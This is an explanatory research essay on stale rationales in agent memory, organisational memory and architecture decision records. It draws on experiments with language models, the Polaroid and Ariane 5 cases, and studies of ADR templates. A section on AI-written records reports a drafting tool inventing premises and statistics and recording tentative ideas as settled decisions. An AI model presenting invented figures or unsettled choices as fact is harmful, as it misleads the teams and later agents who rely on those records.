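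Better evidence that models defend their earlier choices comes from a simpler task. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. Each model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers sometimes left the model's first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

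Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When it was given advice that contradicted its first answer, it changed its answer in 39.2% and 85.0% of cases, respectively. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. They found the same bias in the larger Gemma 3 27B and in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

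Kumaran and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the bias. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the model changed a displayed wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, which suggests it doesn't just copy the answer it is shown. To test whether the model gives more weight to text in the prompt than to what it learned in training, they invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the evidence were both there. The bias remained, and the model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

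The most telling test changed only the attribution. When the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size, showing that answer barely changed how often the model departed from it (33.2% when visible, 31.3% when hidden). If the model were simply relying on a written answer, it should not matter much which of two similar models wrote it, so this looks like a bias toward the model's own choice.

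Besides being attached to their first answers, the models overreacted to disagreement. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would justify. When it could see that answer, it stayed slightly too confident in it even after contrary advice. So when a user objects to an earlier decision, an agent might hold on to it a little too firmly if it can see the decision, and give way too easily if it can't.

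It is unclear how far this applies to memory. The first answer appeared in the same conversation, as the model's own turn. A model might treat a month-old note in a project file as its own work, as a colleague's, or as neither. The first answer also came without reasons.

### When a note outlives the fact it records

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) comes closest to testing stored reasoning directly. Its agent tidies a small file system by moving unlocked log files to an archive, and it must never touch locked ones. Occasionally, a background job switches a file's lock and reports which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the earlier history. It can always see that history and every command it has issued. Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the agent could also see the notes from its earlier replies, such as "beta.log is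 unlocked", and whether it reasoned before each new command.

The notes helped while they were true. In 75 cases where a note correctly described a file as locked, Qwen3-8B, working without fresh reasoning, tried to move the file 19 times with the notes removed and 3 times with them kept.

In another 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then the background job locked it. Here the notes did harm, raising the number of times the model tried to move the locked file without fresh reasoning from 10 to 31. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did so 17 times with its notes.

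Fresh reasoning made the models respond to the change, though not reliably. Mouseli and Moayedi compared what the model did with and without the switch, on a scale from 0 (no overall response) to 1 (its action always followed the new state). Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 with notes but no fresh reasoning, and 0.33 with both. Even with both, it tried to move the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases.

Those 21 errors seem to come from confusing one announcement with another, not from defending the old note. In every one, the same file had also been switched earlier, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was now unlocked. When the researchers numbered the announcements and explained that each was a separate event, errors fell from 26 to 13 in a new run of the same cases. Clearer numbering should have made little difference if the model had been defending its note.

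One result suggests that records can make revision easier. When Qwen3-8B reasoned afresh, it scored 0.14 higher with its old notes than without them, perhaps because a clear statement of the old state makes it easier to work out what a switch has done.

Fresh reasoning has a weakness too, because the model tends to do whatever the reasoning concludes. In a separate test, Mouseli and Moayedi took reasoning that Qwen3-8B had written about an unlocked file and inserted it, as the model's current thinking, into an identical history where the file was locked. The model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. It never moved the file when it used its own reasoning about the locked file. An agent that copies an old rationale into its new plan, instead of working through the question again, could make the same mistake.

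The evidence is stronger for misplaced trust in old notes than for defence. The file-system agent mostly overlooked the change or misread it. Nakayashiki's models followed the newer record whenever they had looked it up, which is evidence against strong attachment to the old one. The best evidence for defence is Kumaran and colleagues' attribution test, which concerns bare answers to quiz questions. Both conclusions rely on results from small or older models.

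Neither finding isolates the effect of recording a reason. The file-system notes state facts ("this file is unlocked"), not reasons for a choice. Deleting reasons also doesn't necessarily lead an agent to drop a decision, since the coding agent in *Wait...what was I doing?* often kept its approach after losing the reasoning behind it.

### An experiment that would separate the two ideas

None of these studies holds a decision fixed and varies only whether its reasons are stored. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Each agent would inherit the same project, with a working queue in PostgreSQL and a memory note that begins "Keep the job queue in PostgreSQL, not Redis." Only the rest of the note would differ between agents.

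| Version of the note | Text after the decision |
|---|---|
| Decision only | None |
| Neutral detail | The queue table is called "jobs", and a worker reads it every second. |
| Checkable premises | Load is under 50 jobs a second, and the operations team does not run Redis. |
| General argument | One system is simpler to run than two. |

The neutral version controls for length, since a longer note might carry more weight whatever it contains. The decision must be worded the same way in every version, because wording that sounds settled may itself discourage checking. Comparing the last two versions would test whether general arguments still influence models after the facts behind them have been discredited, as they did with the Stanford students.

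The agent would then get an ordinary task, such as adding a feature that puts more jobs on the queue. In half of the runs, both premises would still hold. In the other half, the operations team would be running Redis, and the load would be high enough for the PostgreSQL queue to fail a test prepared in advance. Without that test, researchers couldn't tell whether staying with PostgreSQL was a sound decision or a stubborn one.

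The main result would be the agent's responsiveness:

responsiveness = share of runs that keep PostgreSQL when the premises hold − share that keep it when they fail

Results should include both shares as well as the difference between them. In an invented example, agents given only the decision keep PostgreSQL in 80% of runs when the premises hold and 60% when they fail, while agents also given the premises keep it in 98% and 65%. The recorded reasons would have raised responsiveness from 20 points to 33, but also made agents slightly more likely to keep a decision whose premises had failed. Both of the original ideas would be partly right. Testing only failed premises would show the entrenchment but miss the benefit.

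Two further variations would test whether agents keep an old decision because they trust the note or because they are defending their own choice. The first would show the current load in the task itself in some runs and require the agent to open the dashboard to find it in others. If agents keep the old decision only when they have to open the dashboard, they are trusting the note. The second would attribute the note to the agent in half of the runs and to a colleague in the other half. If agents who have seen the new load keep the decision more often when it is attributed to them, they are defending it.

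Writing a reason may also affect an agent in a way that reading one doesn't, as it may have affected the students. To test this, the researchers could assign the decision to every agent, have each one write its own justification, and delete the justification from half of the notes before the next session.

Without that last variation, there are 32 combinations (four notes, two states of the world, two ways of presenting the load and two authors). At 100 runs each, that is 3,200 runs, about half as many as Barkett and colleagues ran.

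## What did research on organisations find about decisions that outlive their reasons?

Companies often keep following a rule after everyone who knew the reason for it has left. Management researchers have studied how this happens since at least the 1980s. Most of their work is theory or detailed study of single companies, so it is much better at explaining how old decisions survive than at showing how often they do.

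### Where an organisation keeps its decisions

Much of this research builds on "Organizational Memory" (1991), an article by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. Anderson and Sun (2010), in *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)*, counted more than 300 later articles that cited it. Walsh and Ungson split a remembered decision into the problem that prompted it (the stimulus) and what the organisation did about it (the response). In their account, which Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* summarises, organisations spread this information across five places, with no central store. The last column of the table applies each place to the job queue from earlier sections, as if a human team ran it.

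| Store | What it keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What people remember | The engineer who chose PostgreSQL remembers the load and the case for Redis |
| Culture | Shared language and ways of seeing problems | A general feeling that fewer systems are better |
| Transformations | Procedures for getting work done | A checklist for new background jobs that starts with a PostgreSQL table |
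| Structure | Roles and responsibilities | Nobody's job includes running Redis |
| Ecology | The physical workplace | The database team sits next to the application team |

Only the engineer remembers in any detail what prompted the decision. When the engineer leaves, nobody knows what the load was, but people who follow the checklist still put every new job in PostgreSQL.

Levitt and March (1988) describe the same loss in *Organizational Learning*. They argue that organisations learn by turning experience into routines, such as rules and procedures, and that routines preserve "the lessons, but not the history". A newcomer can follow a routine competently without knowing what it was for. Walsh and Ungson worried that people would then apply the usual response automatically in a situation that needs a different one.

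The five stores leave out the organisation's own files and databases, which are the store most like an agent's memory. Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, assume this was an oversight. They also object that Walsh and Ungson present no data and cite no empirical studies. The list is useful for working out where a reason might be missing, but it isn't evidence of where reasons usually disappear.

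### How practice keeps a worse method in use

A method can also outlast a better one because people have had more practice with it. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. It starts from a familiar pattern in manufacturing, where each unit takes less labour as a factory makes more of them. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and 1940s found roughly this relationship:

labour for the *n*th unit = labour for the first unit × *n*⁻ᵃ

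The constant *a* reflects how fast people learn. Suppose a team can do a job by an old method or a new one. At any level of experience, the new method takes 20% less time. With either method, the time per job falls by 20% each time the team's experience with that method doubles, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.32.

| Jobs done with that method | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
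| Old method, hours per job | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| New method, hours per job | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The team has done 16 jobs the old way when the new method appears. The next job would take about 4 hours with the old method and 8 with the new one, so the team stays with the old. That job makes the team slightly faster with the old method, so a team that chooses job by job will never switch. If it did switch, the new method would be faster from the 17th job after the switch, and the team would have made up the time lost on learning after about 67 jobs. The old method is therefore a trap only if the team has more than about 67 jobs left, and a team with only 30 left should keep using it.

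This can happen even when every premise stays true. "The old method is faster for us" is true every time the team checks, so rechecking it only confirms the decision. To get out of this situation, the team would have to ask how fast each method would be after equal practice, and it has no data on that because it has never used the new method.

According to Levitt and March, the trap is less likely when the new method is much better. If the first job with it took 3 hours instead of 8, the team would switch at once. The trap is also less likely when people learn a new method quickly, but more likely when they settle quickly on whichever method seems to work.

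Levitt and March also describe superstitious learning, in which people draw a confident but wrong conclusion about what caused a result. In very good times almost any routine succeeds, so an organisation becomes committed to whatever it tried first. Either PostgreSQL or Redis could handle a lightly loaded queue, so months without trouble are weak evidence that PostgreSQL was the better choice. An agent that writes "queue working well" after every session could easily mistake those notes for strong evidence.

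Dorothy Leonard-Barton (1992) studied a similar problem in 20 development projects at five firms. She found that a firm's core capabilities, the things it is unusually good at, could also hold back new products, and she called them core rigidities when they did. The capabilities included skills, technical systems and management systems, but she stressed that they were also rooted in the firm's values. A new tool doesn't change those values, which include the kinds of work the firm respects.

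### Forgetting on purpose

Bo Hedberg (1981) argued in "How Organizations Learn and Unlearn" that organisations have to discard obsolete knowledge as well as gain new knowledge. Some researchers doubt that unlearning needs its own name. George Huber (1991), for example, considered it a form of learning that happens to reduce the range of things an organisation might do.

Levitt and March, citing Hedberg, observe that new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. Replacing leaders is therefore one way to get old decisions re-examined, although the new leaders may also judge good decisions unfairly.

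Organisations also forget without meaning to. In *Remembrance of things past* (2004), Martin de Holan and Phillips developed a theory of forgetting from case studies of international business alliances. They and Thomas Lawrence sorted forgetting into four types in *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review.

| | Established knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
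| By accident | Memory decay | Failure to capture |
| On purpose | Unlearning | Avoiding bad habits |

All four have counterparts in agent memory. Memory decay occurs when a summary drops an old instruction, and failure to capture occurs when a session ends before the agent saves its notes. Deleting the PostgreSQL note would be unlearning. An agent that declines to save a general lesson from two failed calls is avoiding a bad habit.

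A policy that protects against one type of problem can cause another. If a company throws out too much knowledge, it has to pay to reinvent it or buy it back, and if it throws out too little, old knowledge keeps it from changing. An agent that deletes all notes older than six months throws out too much, because a note's age is a poor guide to whether anybody still needs it.

### Records that lose their context

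Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits and personnel rules at a Silicon Valley company. They analysed one call in detail. An employee they call Michelle couldn't buy discounted glasses because the eye-care provider had no record that she was covered. Joan, who took the call, found Michelle listed as covered in a company database built from payroll data, but nothing in either record showed why they differed.

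Joan relied on the payroll-based database because she knew the company treated it as the authority on benefits. She asked a senior colleague, who advised her to find out what the provider needed and then refer the problem to the benefits department. But Joan remembered an earlier case in which the provider had accepted the hotline's word. She phoned the provider and persuaded it that Michelle was covered, so she didn't need to involve the department.

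Joan relied mostly on her own knowledge to choose between these sources. She didn't know how the payroll staff had created the record, and Ackerman and Halverson argue that this is normal. People have to strip out context before others can use a record. Hotline staff had to start forming an answer within about a minute, so a record with its full history would have been useless to them.

The reader then has to reconstruct some of it by working out which parts of the original situation mattered and whether they have changed since. Ackerman and Halverson think this may be "nearly impossible" for someone with a limited view of the organisation. Reused software can cause the same difficulty, as it did in the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. An agent that opens an eight-month-old note is in a similar position to Joan, but it lacks her five years of experience at the company.

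The call ended well, so it is better evidence of what successful reuse requires than of how often reuse fails. Ackerman and Halverson acknowledge that a single call may not be representative.

### Polaroid and the profits from film

Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied how the instant-camera company Polaroid responded to digital photography. Gavetti later retold the story in the Tuck School of Business's *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. The two main beliefs of Polaroid's managers were that new technology created its own markets and that the money in photography came from film and other supplies. The company therefore sold cameras at or below cost and made its profit on film.

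This had worked well. Sales grew 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides that draws on the study.

Polaroid also anticipated digital photography. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 it was spending more than 40% of its research and development budget on the field. By 1993 the group had a working megapixel camera for consumers, arguably the first of its kind.

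Selling digital cameras conflicted with the belief about film. One manager described the business model to the researchers as "the razor/blade … so we make money with the film". The digital group thought Polaroid should sell the camera anyway, but senior managers overruled it and had it work on a digital X-ray machine, which failed. Polaroid didn't release its PDC-2000 digital camera until 1996, when it was priced at $3,000 to $5,000. As of 1997, digital imaging had lost $120–130 million and established products still brought in over 90% of revenue. The company declared bankruptcy in 2001.

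Polaroid's managers knew that the technology was changing and spent heavily on it, but still judged each product by whether it would sell film. This resembles the gap in the STALE benchmark between recognising a change and acting on it. Tripsas and Gavetti attribute the managers' behaviour to their beliefs, and there is some support for this in the fact that the digital group, in the same company, reached the opposite conclusion. But self-interest would explain the disagreement about equally well, since the digital group's future depended on digital products and the senior managers were responsible for a business that depended on film.

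There is also an economic explanation. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey*, a study of Polaroid's larger rival, notes that an established firm has less incentive to invest in a technology that could take sales from its existing products. Polaroid's managers may have been right that digital cameras would never earn as much as film had. Imperial College London describes Polaroid as a top seller of digital cameras by the late 1990s, but the company still went bankrupt.

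The Polaroid case is good evidence that a company can spot a change, invest in it for over a decade and still judge products by an old rule. It is much weaker evidence that the old rule caused the bankruptcy. Tripsas and Gavetti published their diagnosis before the bankruptcy, so they weren't trying to explain it in hindsight. Gavetti later made the stronger claim that Polaroid "failed because its management team refused to adapt its beliefs", which one company's history can't establish.

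### Which findings apply to agents

The loss of reasons and context should carry over to agents, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. An agent that reads "Keep the job queue in PostgreSQL" in a later session has no more information about the original situation than a new employee does, and often less, since it can't remember a similar case unless somebody saved one. Unlike Joan, an agent can read a long document in seconds, so its notes can keep more of their context, or at least a link to it. The agent still has to work out what has changed.

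The competency trap probably applies to agents in part, because scripts, tests and notes build up around the method in use. With 40 notes on the PostgreSQL queue and none on Redis, the next job will be quicker in PostgreSQL. But an agent with fixed weights doesn't get better at PostgreSQL through practice, and its training already covered a good deal about Redis. None of the experiments in earlier sections tests whether this accumulated material keeps agents on a worse method.

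Running many copies of an agent could also make a decision look better supported than it is. Levitt and March warn that when organisations share experience that isn't independent, they tend to overestimate how much of it there is. Part of what each one learns from the others may echo what it already believed. Suppose 50 sessions read the PostgreSQL note, follow it and each record that PostgreSQL is the team's standard. A later session finds 50 apparent confirmations of one decision. Human colleagues at least bring experience from other jobs, while these sessions share both a model and a note. If the note is in one shared file, a single correction reaches every later session, but if each session has its own copy, somebody has to find all 50.

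Reliable retrieval can also hinder learning. Levitt and March point out that people who look things up haphazardly sometimes check whether a rule still makes sense, or try something else by accident and find that it works. They expected the expert systems of the 1980s to make learning harder by removing these accidents. An agent that loads the same instruction file at the start of every session seems open to the same objection.

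Findings that depend on careers and status are much less likely to apply to agents. According to Levitt and March, giving a department responsibility for a policy creates advocates for it, who tend to blame a failure on half-hearted effort instead of the policy. An agent has no department to protect, although a prompt can give it a role with similar interests. There is limited evidence that models defend their own earlier choices, which would be the counterpart of escalation of commitment.

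Some remedies that help organisations also work less well for agents. Restarting an agent, for example, is a poor substitute for replacing a manager. A new chief executive can gain from finding a predecessor's mistakes and brings different experience, but a new session usually lacks both that motive and the different experience. Giving the session the current facts without the old decision and asking what it would choose might work better.

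An agent loses a note as soon as somebody deletes it, whereas a group of managers can't discard a belief that quickly. But the decision it records may also be built into the code, the tests and later notes, just as a company's old choices persist in its checklists and job descriptions. Deleting only the PostgreSQL note would leave the queue in place and remove the only record of why it was there.

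## How do architecture decision records deal with changed premises?

When software teams that keep architecture decision records (ADRs) replace a decision, they mark the old record as replaced and keep it on file, so a move from PostgreSQL to Redis wouldn't erase the reason for choosing PostgreSQL. This works well once somebody has noticed that a premise changed. ADRs do much less to help anyone notice, partly because the most popular templates have no required section for what a decision depends on.

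### From argument maps to one-page records

In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised a notation called the issue-based information system, or IBIS, for planning problems on which people disagree. Its users write down an issue (where should the job queue go?), the positions people take on it (PostgreSQL or Redis) and the arguments for and against each. Later researchers adapted the idea to software and other design work, and called the recorded reasoning "design rationale". One successor to IBIS added a link to show when the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, which is useful to know if the answer it depends on changes. But a format strict enough for a computer to process took designers longer to fill in and interrupted their work.

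Tyree and Akerman (2005), in *Architecture decisions*, proposed a template for working software teams, based on practice at the bank Capital One. It has a field for assumptions, separate from the argument for the decision. In the version in Slab's *Architecture decision description*, the field covers assumptions including those about cost, schedule and technology. The queue's load and the absence of Redis would both go in this field.

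In the same year, Anton Jansen and Jan Bosch argued that a software architecture is best understood as a set of design decisions. Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026), in *One Size Fits All?*, credit them with the term "knowledge vaporization" for the loss of design knowledge that exists only in people's heads. One effect is that teams keep obsolete decisions in place.

In *Architectural Decisions* (2020), the software architect Olaf Zimmermann recalls that he designed a detailed format for decision records that several projects could share, but found that the records took too much work to maintain. On later projects, the senior people paying for the work wanted each decision on a single slide. He now advises against logs of more than 100 entries.

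Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the blog of the software company Cognitect, describes an ADR as a text file of one or two pages, stored with the code, with five parts: title, context, decision, status and consequences. The context section sets out the situation in neutral language but doesn't separate the facts that the decision depends on from general background, so the template in effect drops the assumptions field.

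The MADR template, which dates from 2017, adds the options considered, with their pros and cons. According to Zimmermann's *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (2022), a team might use the optional "More Information" section at the end to record its assumptions and say when to revisit the decision. Another optional section, "Confirmation", covers whether the team has carried out the decision. Language models may be able to help with that check, the subject of *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026). But code can follow a decision even after the reasons for it no longer apply. MADR's date field holds the date of the last update, so a small edit could make an old rationale look recent.

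Nogueira and colleagues compared five templates. Two of the researchers first scored all five and ranked Nygard's and MADR highest. Then 33 software engineering students used those two, and Nygard's did better overall. Templates scored higher in this stage if students could fill them in quickly, without much help, and would recommend them to others. To test comprehension, the researchers checked whether students could identify a record's decision, context and consequences. Students didn't have to work out whether a record was out of date. The experiment supports using short templates to get decisions written down, but it doesn't show which template works better after a premise fails.

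### Why teams keep old records

An ADR is "proposed" while the team discusses it and "accepted" once they agree. If a later ADR changes or reverses the decision, the team marks the old one "superseded" or "deprecated" and links to the replacement. In common usage, a deprecated decision no longer applies but may have no replacement. MADR adds "rejected" for proposals the team turned down.

Nygard keeps the old record instead of editing it because people still need to know what the decision used to be. Suppose the team moved the queue to Redis and rewrote the PostgreSQL record to match. The cap on bulk emails, which an agent had introduced to reduce the load on PostgreSQL, would have no explanation. Version control would preserve the earlier text, but a reader would have to suspect that it existed and look for it.

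Editing also makes the reasons less trustworthy. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on American administrative law, under which courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time. A record written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader can't tell it from a rationalisation. If the team keeps PostgreSQL for a new reason, superseding the first ADR with a second, rather than editing it, would show that the choice stayed the same but the reason for it changed.

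None of the statuses describes a decision whose premises have failed but which nobody has reconsidered. After the load outgrows PostgreSQL, the record keeps the status "accepted" until the team agrees on a replacement, so an agent that ignores superseded records would still follow it.

Nygard warned that a newcomer who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can only accept it blindly or reverse it blindly. He expected that if the reasons were recorded, changes in the project would make it clear when to change a decision. But this works only if the person who notices a change, such as rising load, also remembers or happens to read the record of the decision it affects, such as one about a queue.

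### The queue decision as a full record

In Nygard's format, the queue decision might look like this:

> **ADR 12: Keep the job queue in PostgreSQL**
>
> **Status:** Accepted
>
> **Context:** The application needs a queue for background jobs, such as sending receipts. It already uses PostgreSQL. Load is under 50 jobs a second, and the operations team does not run Redis.
>
> **Decision:** We will keep the job queue in PostgreSQL, not Redis.
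>
> **Consequences:** The operations team has one fewer system to run. The queue competes with the application's other database queries, and jobs will wait longer if load outgrows the server.

This is more useful than the two-sentence note because it describes the expected problem. But it doesn't give the load at which the decision would stop making sense. Fifty jobs a second was the situation on the day, and a reader who finds that the load is now 80 can't tell whether that matters. The record also doesn't explain whether the decision needs both premises. A team could add these fields, in which the numbers are invented:

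| Added field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Load stays below 300 jobs a second, the most this server handled in a load test. Check the queue dashboard. |
| Premise 2 | Redis would be a new system for the operations team. Check their list of supported services. |
| How they combine | PostgreSQL needs premise 1. If only premise 2 fails, Redis becomes cheaper to adopt but PostgreSQL still works. |
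| Owner | Lead developer of the application team |
| Review date | Six months after acceptance |
| Reopen early if | Load stays above 200 jobs a second for a week |

The threshold for reopening is lower than the server's limit because moving a queue takes time. The owner is a role because a named person may leave. Brandes points out that existing ADR formats have no place for who had the authority to decide, what the decision doesn't cover or how to challenge it. The owner and the reopening condition partly fill that gap.

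What happens next depends on how much of this the team wrote down and whether anything is watching the load:

| Version of the record | Load rises to 80 jobs a second | Load stays at 250 for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence note | The stated premise is false, but nobody hears about it. A reader who checks can't tell whether it matters. | Still nobody hears about it, and the queue is close to its limit. |
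| Nygard's format | The same, although a reader can see what problem to expect. | The team probably finds out when jobs start to run late. |
| Added fields, no alert | Premise 1 still holds, so a reader who checks can safely keep the decision. | The owner finds out at the review, or an agent does if it checks the dashboard first. |
| Added fields and a dashboard alert | Premise 1 still holds, and no alert goes off. | The alert goes to the owner, who reopens the decision with time to spare. |

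In the two columns, the added fields prevent a pointless review at 80 jobs a second and a late review at 250.

The new fields can go stale too. The limit of 300 came from one server and one mix of jobs, and it would be wrong if either changed. The fields also take time to write and maintain, which put people off the older formats. They are probably worth using only for decisions that would be hard to reverse and that depend on something likely to change. No experiment seems to have tested whether fields like these get teams to revisit decisions sooner.

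### What open-source projects do with their records

Most evidence on how ADRs are used comes from public GitHub projects. *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl et al.) found that few projects used ADRs, though the number was growing every year. About half of the repositories with ADRs had only one to five. *Context Matters* (2026) interprets this as a sign that many teams give up after a trial. That is plausible, but some of these projects may be small or new and have made few decisions worth recording.

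Many records also skip the first stage of the life cycle. Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, examined 5,800 ADRs and found that teams had opened about 63% of them directly as "accepted" or the equivalent. The teams may well have discussed these decisions elsewhere, such as in a meeting, but a later reader can't tell from the record how firm the agreement was or which premises people doubted.

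It is harder to find out how many ADRs are out of date. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for storing reasons in the messages that accompany code changes, says that ADRs "routinely go stale" but gives no rate. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, collected 1,060 ADRs from 36 repositories and found that teams had superseded 66 of them, or about 6%. Seven of the 66 were not marked as superseded in the status field, and the researchers identified them only from a link between records. Another 283 ADRs had no status that the researchers' program could read, so an agent that relied on the status field could not tell whether about a quarter of the records had been superseded.

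A supersession rate of 6% could mean that most of the decisions have held up, or that few teams go back to check them.

Sandulu and colleagues also looked for premises that the records leave out. They define a premise narrowly, as an earlier decision whose reversal would force a review of a later one. For example, one ADR for GOV.UK's Content Publisher, a British government system, records a decision to store every revision of a document in the application's own database. This makes sense only because of an earlier decision to keep data locally, which has its own ADR, but the later ADR doesn't mention that decision.

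Two Claude models read 60 decisions, each with up to 40 earlier decisions from the same project, and picked out the premises. They agreed on 61 premises and, for 58 of those, on whether the record referred to the premise. In 16 of the 58 cases (28%), the record did not refer to it. A human annotator who checked 32 of the labels without seeing the models' answers agreed with 30. The exact share is still uncertain because four of the 16 cases no longer appeared when the researchers removed one worked example from the models' instructions and reran the task. But the models may also have missed some cases, since their instructions told them to leave out doubtful ones.

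Simple word matching found only 2 of the 16 unwritten premises. Qwen3.8-27B, a model anyone can download, found about two-thirds of them. Roughly a third of its suggestions were wrong, mostly because it picked an earlier decision on the same topic that the later one didn't depend on. Its suggestions are accurate enough to give a reviewer a list to check, but too unreliable for reopening decisions automatically.

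Unwritten premises matter most if they keep decisions in force after the premises stop being true. Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three accepted ADRs that still depended on a superseded one. That is encouraging, but they searched for unlinked dependents in just 30 of the 66 cases and left out any written after the replacement. They also started from decisions that a team had already replaced, so if the PostgreSQL record were in one of these repositories and nobody had noticed the rising load, they would have counted it as an accepted decision.

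### Ariane 5: an old reason on a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. Their design, and especially their software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

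The error occurred in code that aligned the reference system while the rocket stood still and had no use after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had kept it running for 50 seconds after the system switched to flight mode, so that they could restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed that the engineers didn't want to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

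Two other decisions turned this leftover code into a fatal problem. First, to limit the computer's workload, engineers had left three number conversions unprotected against values that were too large, reasoning that those values had physical limits or a wide safety margin. One of the values depended on horizontal speed, which built up faster on Ariane 5, and it grew too large to convert. Second, the specification required the computer to shut down after any such error. That made sense for a random hardware fault, because a second system could take over, but the second system ran the same software and failed in the same way.

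The alignment feature is a clear example of a stale rationale, since there was a good reason for it on the earlier rockets and none on Ariane 5. The safety margin is a less certain example. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to analyse the unprotected values, so the reasoning behind the margin may have been weak from the start.

The Board's foreword praised the project's documents as complete and traceable, so missing paperwork wasn't the main problem. But the source code didn't directly mention the reason for leaving the conversions unprotected, and the Board concluded that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the reference system's requirements. Even a clearly written limit would have helped little unless somebody compared it with the new flight path.

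The Board argued that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its operating limits, which would have exposed the mismatch. This is close to adding testable premises to an ADR. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, lists the planned corrections, which included switching off the alignment function after lift-off and testing the electronics with simulated flight paths. Equipment makers would also report how their devices behave, including when they fail, and the rocket's designers would tell them how they planned to use each device.

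A review date might not have caught this problem, because it came from a change of rocket rather than the passage of time. Reusing a decision in a new setting should therefore be a reason to reopen it. If a team copies the PostgreSQL queue into a second product, it needs to check that product's load, even if the original record is only a week old.

### Records that AI writes

The effort of writing ADRs has limited their use since the beginning, and AI reduces that effort. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a discussion with 22 practitioners and researchers at a conference in July 2026. Several mentioned documenting decisions as one of the most common and least controversial ways they use AI. They also described ADRs as memory that lasts from one agent session to the next. This was one 90-minute discussion among people who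 chose to attend, so it shows that the practice exists but not how widespread it is.

If agents both write and read the records, a mistake in one record can affect many later sessions. *GADR* (Silva and Gama, 2026) describes a tool that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft ADRs from transcripts of design meetings. The tool extracts possible decisions, criticises and revises its own list, then adds background from the web and other projects' ADRs. Silva and Gama tested it on five meetings, four of them among student teams. Senior architects identified 23 decisions in the transcripts, and the drafts covered about 18.

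Some of the drafts contained premises that nobody had stated. The context section of the record for an online game listed a requirement to support "500 concurrent connections and 5000+ Daily Active Users". The team had never mentioned these figures, and Silva and Gama traced them to an ADR from an unrelated project. Another draft included an invented claim of "93% industry adoption".

An invented premise is harder to deal with than a stale one. If the PostgreSQL record gave a made-up load of 50 jobs a second, an agent that later measured 80 would conclude that the load had risen. It might reopen the decision because of a change that never happened, or keep it for a reason the team never had. Comparing the record with current measurements can't reveal this error, so somebody has to look for the source of the original figure.

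The tool also recorded some tentative ideas as accepted decisions, such as a Python script that participants in one meeting had discussed only as a possibility. A later agent could easily treat such a record as settled and build on it. Starting every AI-written record as "proposed" would help, provided that someone who took part in the decision checks the premises before changing the status.

A quick read is unlikely to catch these errors. Fifteen students rated the drafts for their own projects, and 51 of the 55 ratings described the drafts as clear and complete. The students may have filled in gaps from memory, and a clear and complete draft can still contain a false number.

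Automatic format checks don't solve this either. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented decision records, each version containing one defect, and ran them through a program that checks a record's structure. The program rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose main fields were present but empty. Requiring a field for premises in the template would therefore ensure that every record has the field, but a person or an agent would still have to check that the premises are true and that the team relied on them.

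## Do the files that coding agents read stay true to the code?

The files that coding agents read are mostly accurate about where things are, but their rules about how to build the software are less reliable. In the largest study so far, existing code already broke almost one in five of the checkable rules when they were written. No study has measured how often the reasons behind the rules go out of date.

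### How past decisions get into the files

Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads one called AGENTS.md. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects and found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of them. The typical project with either file had 818 words of instructions. On average, about half of the statements were rules and 30% described the project.

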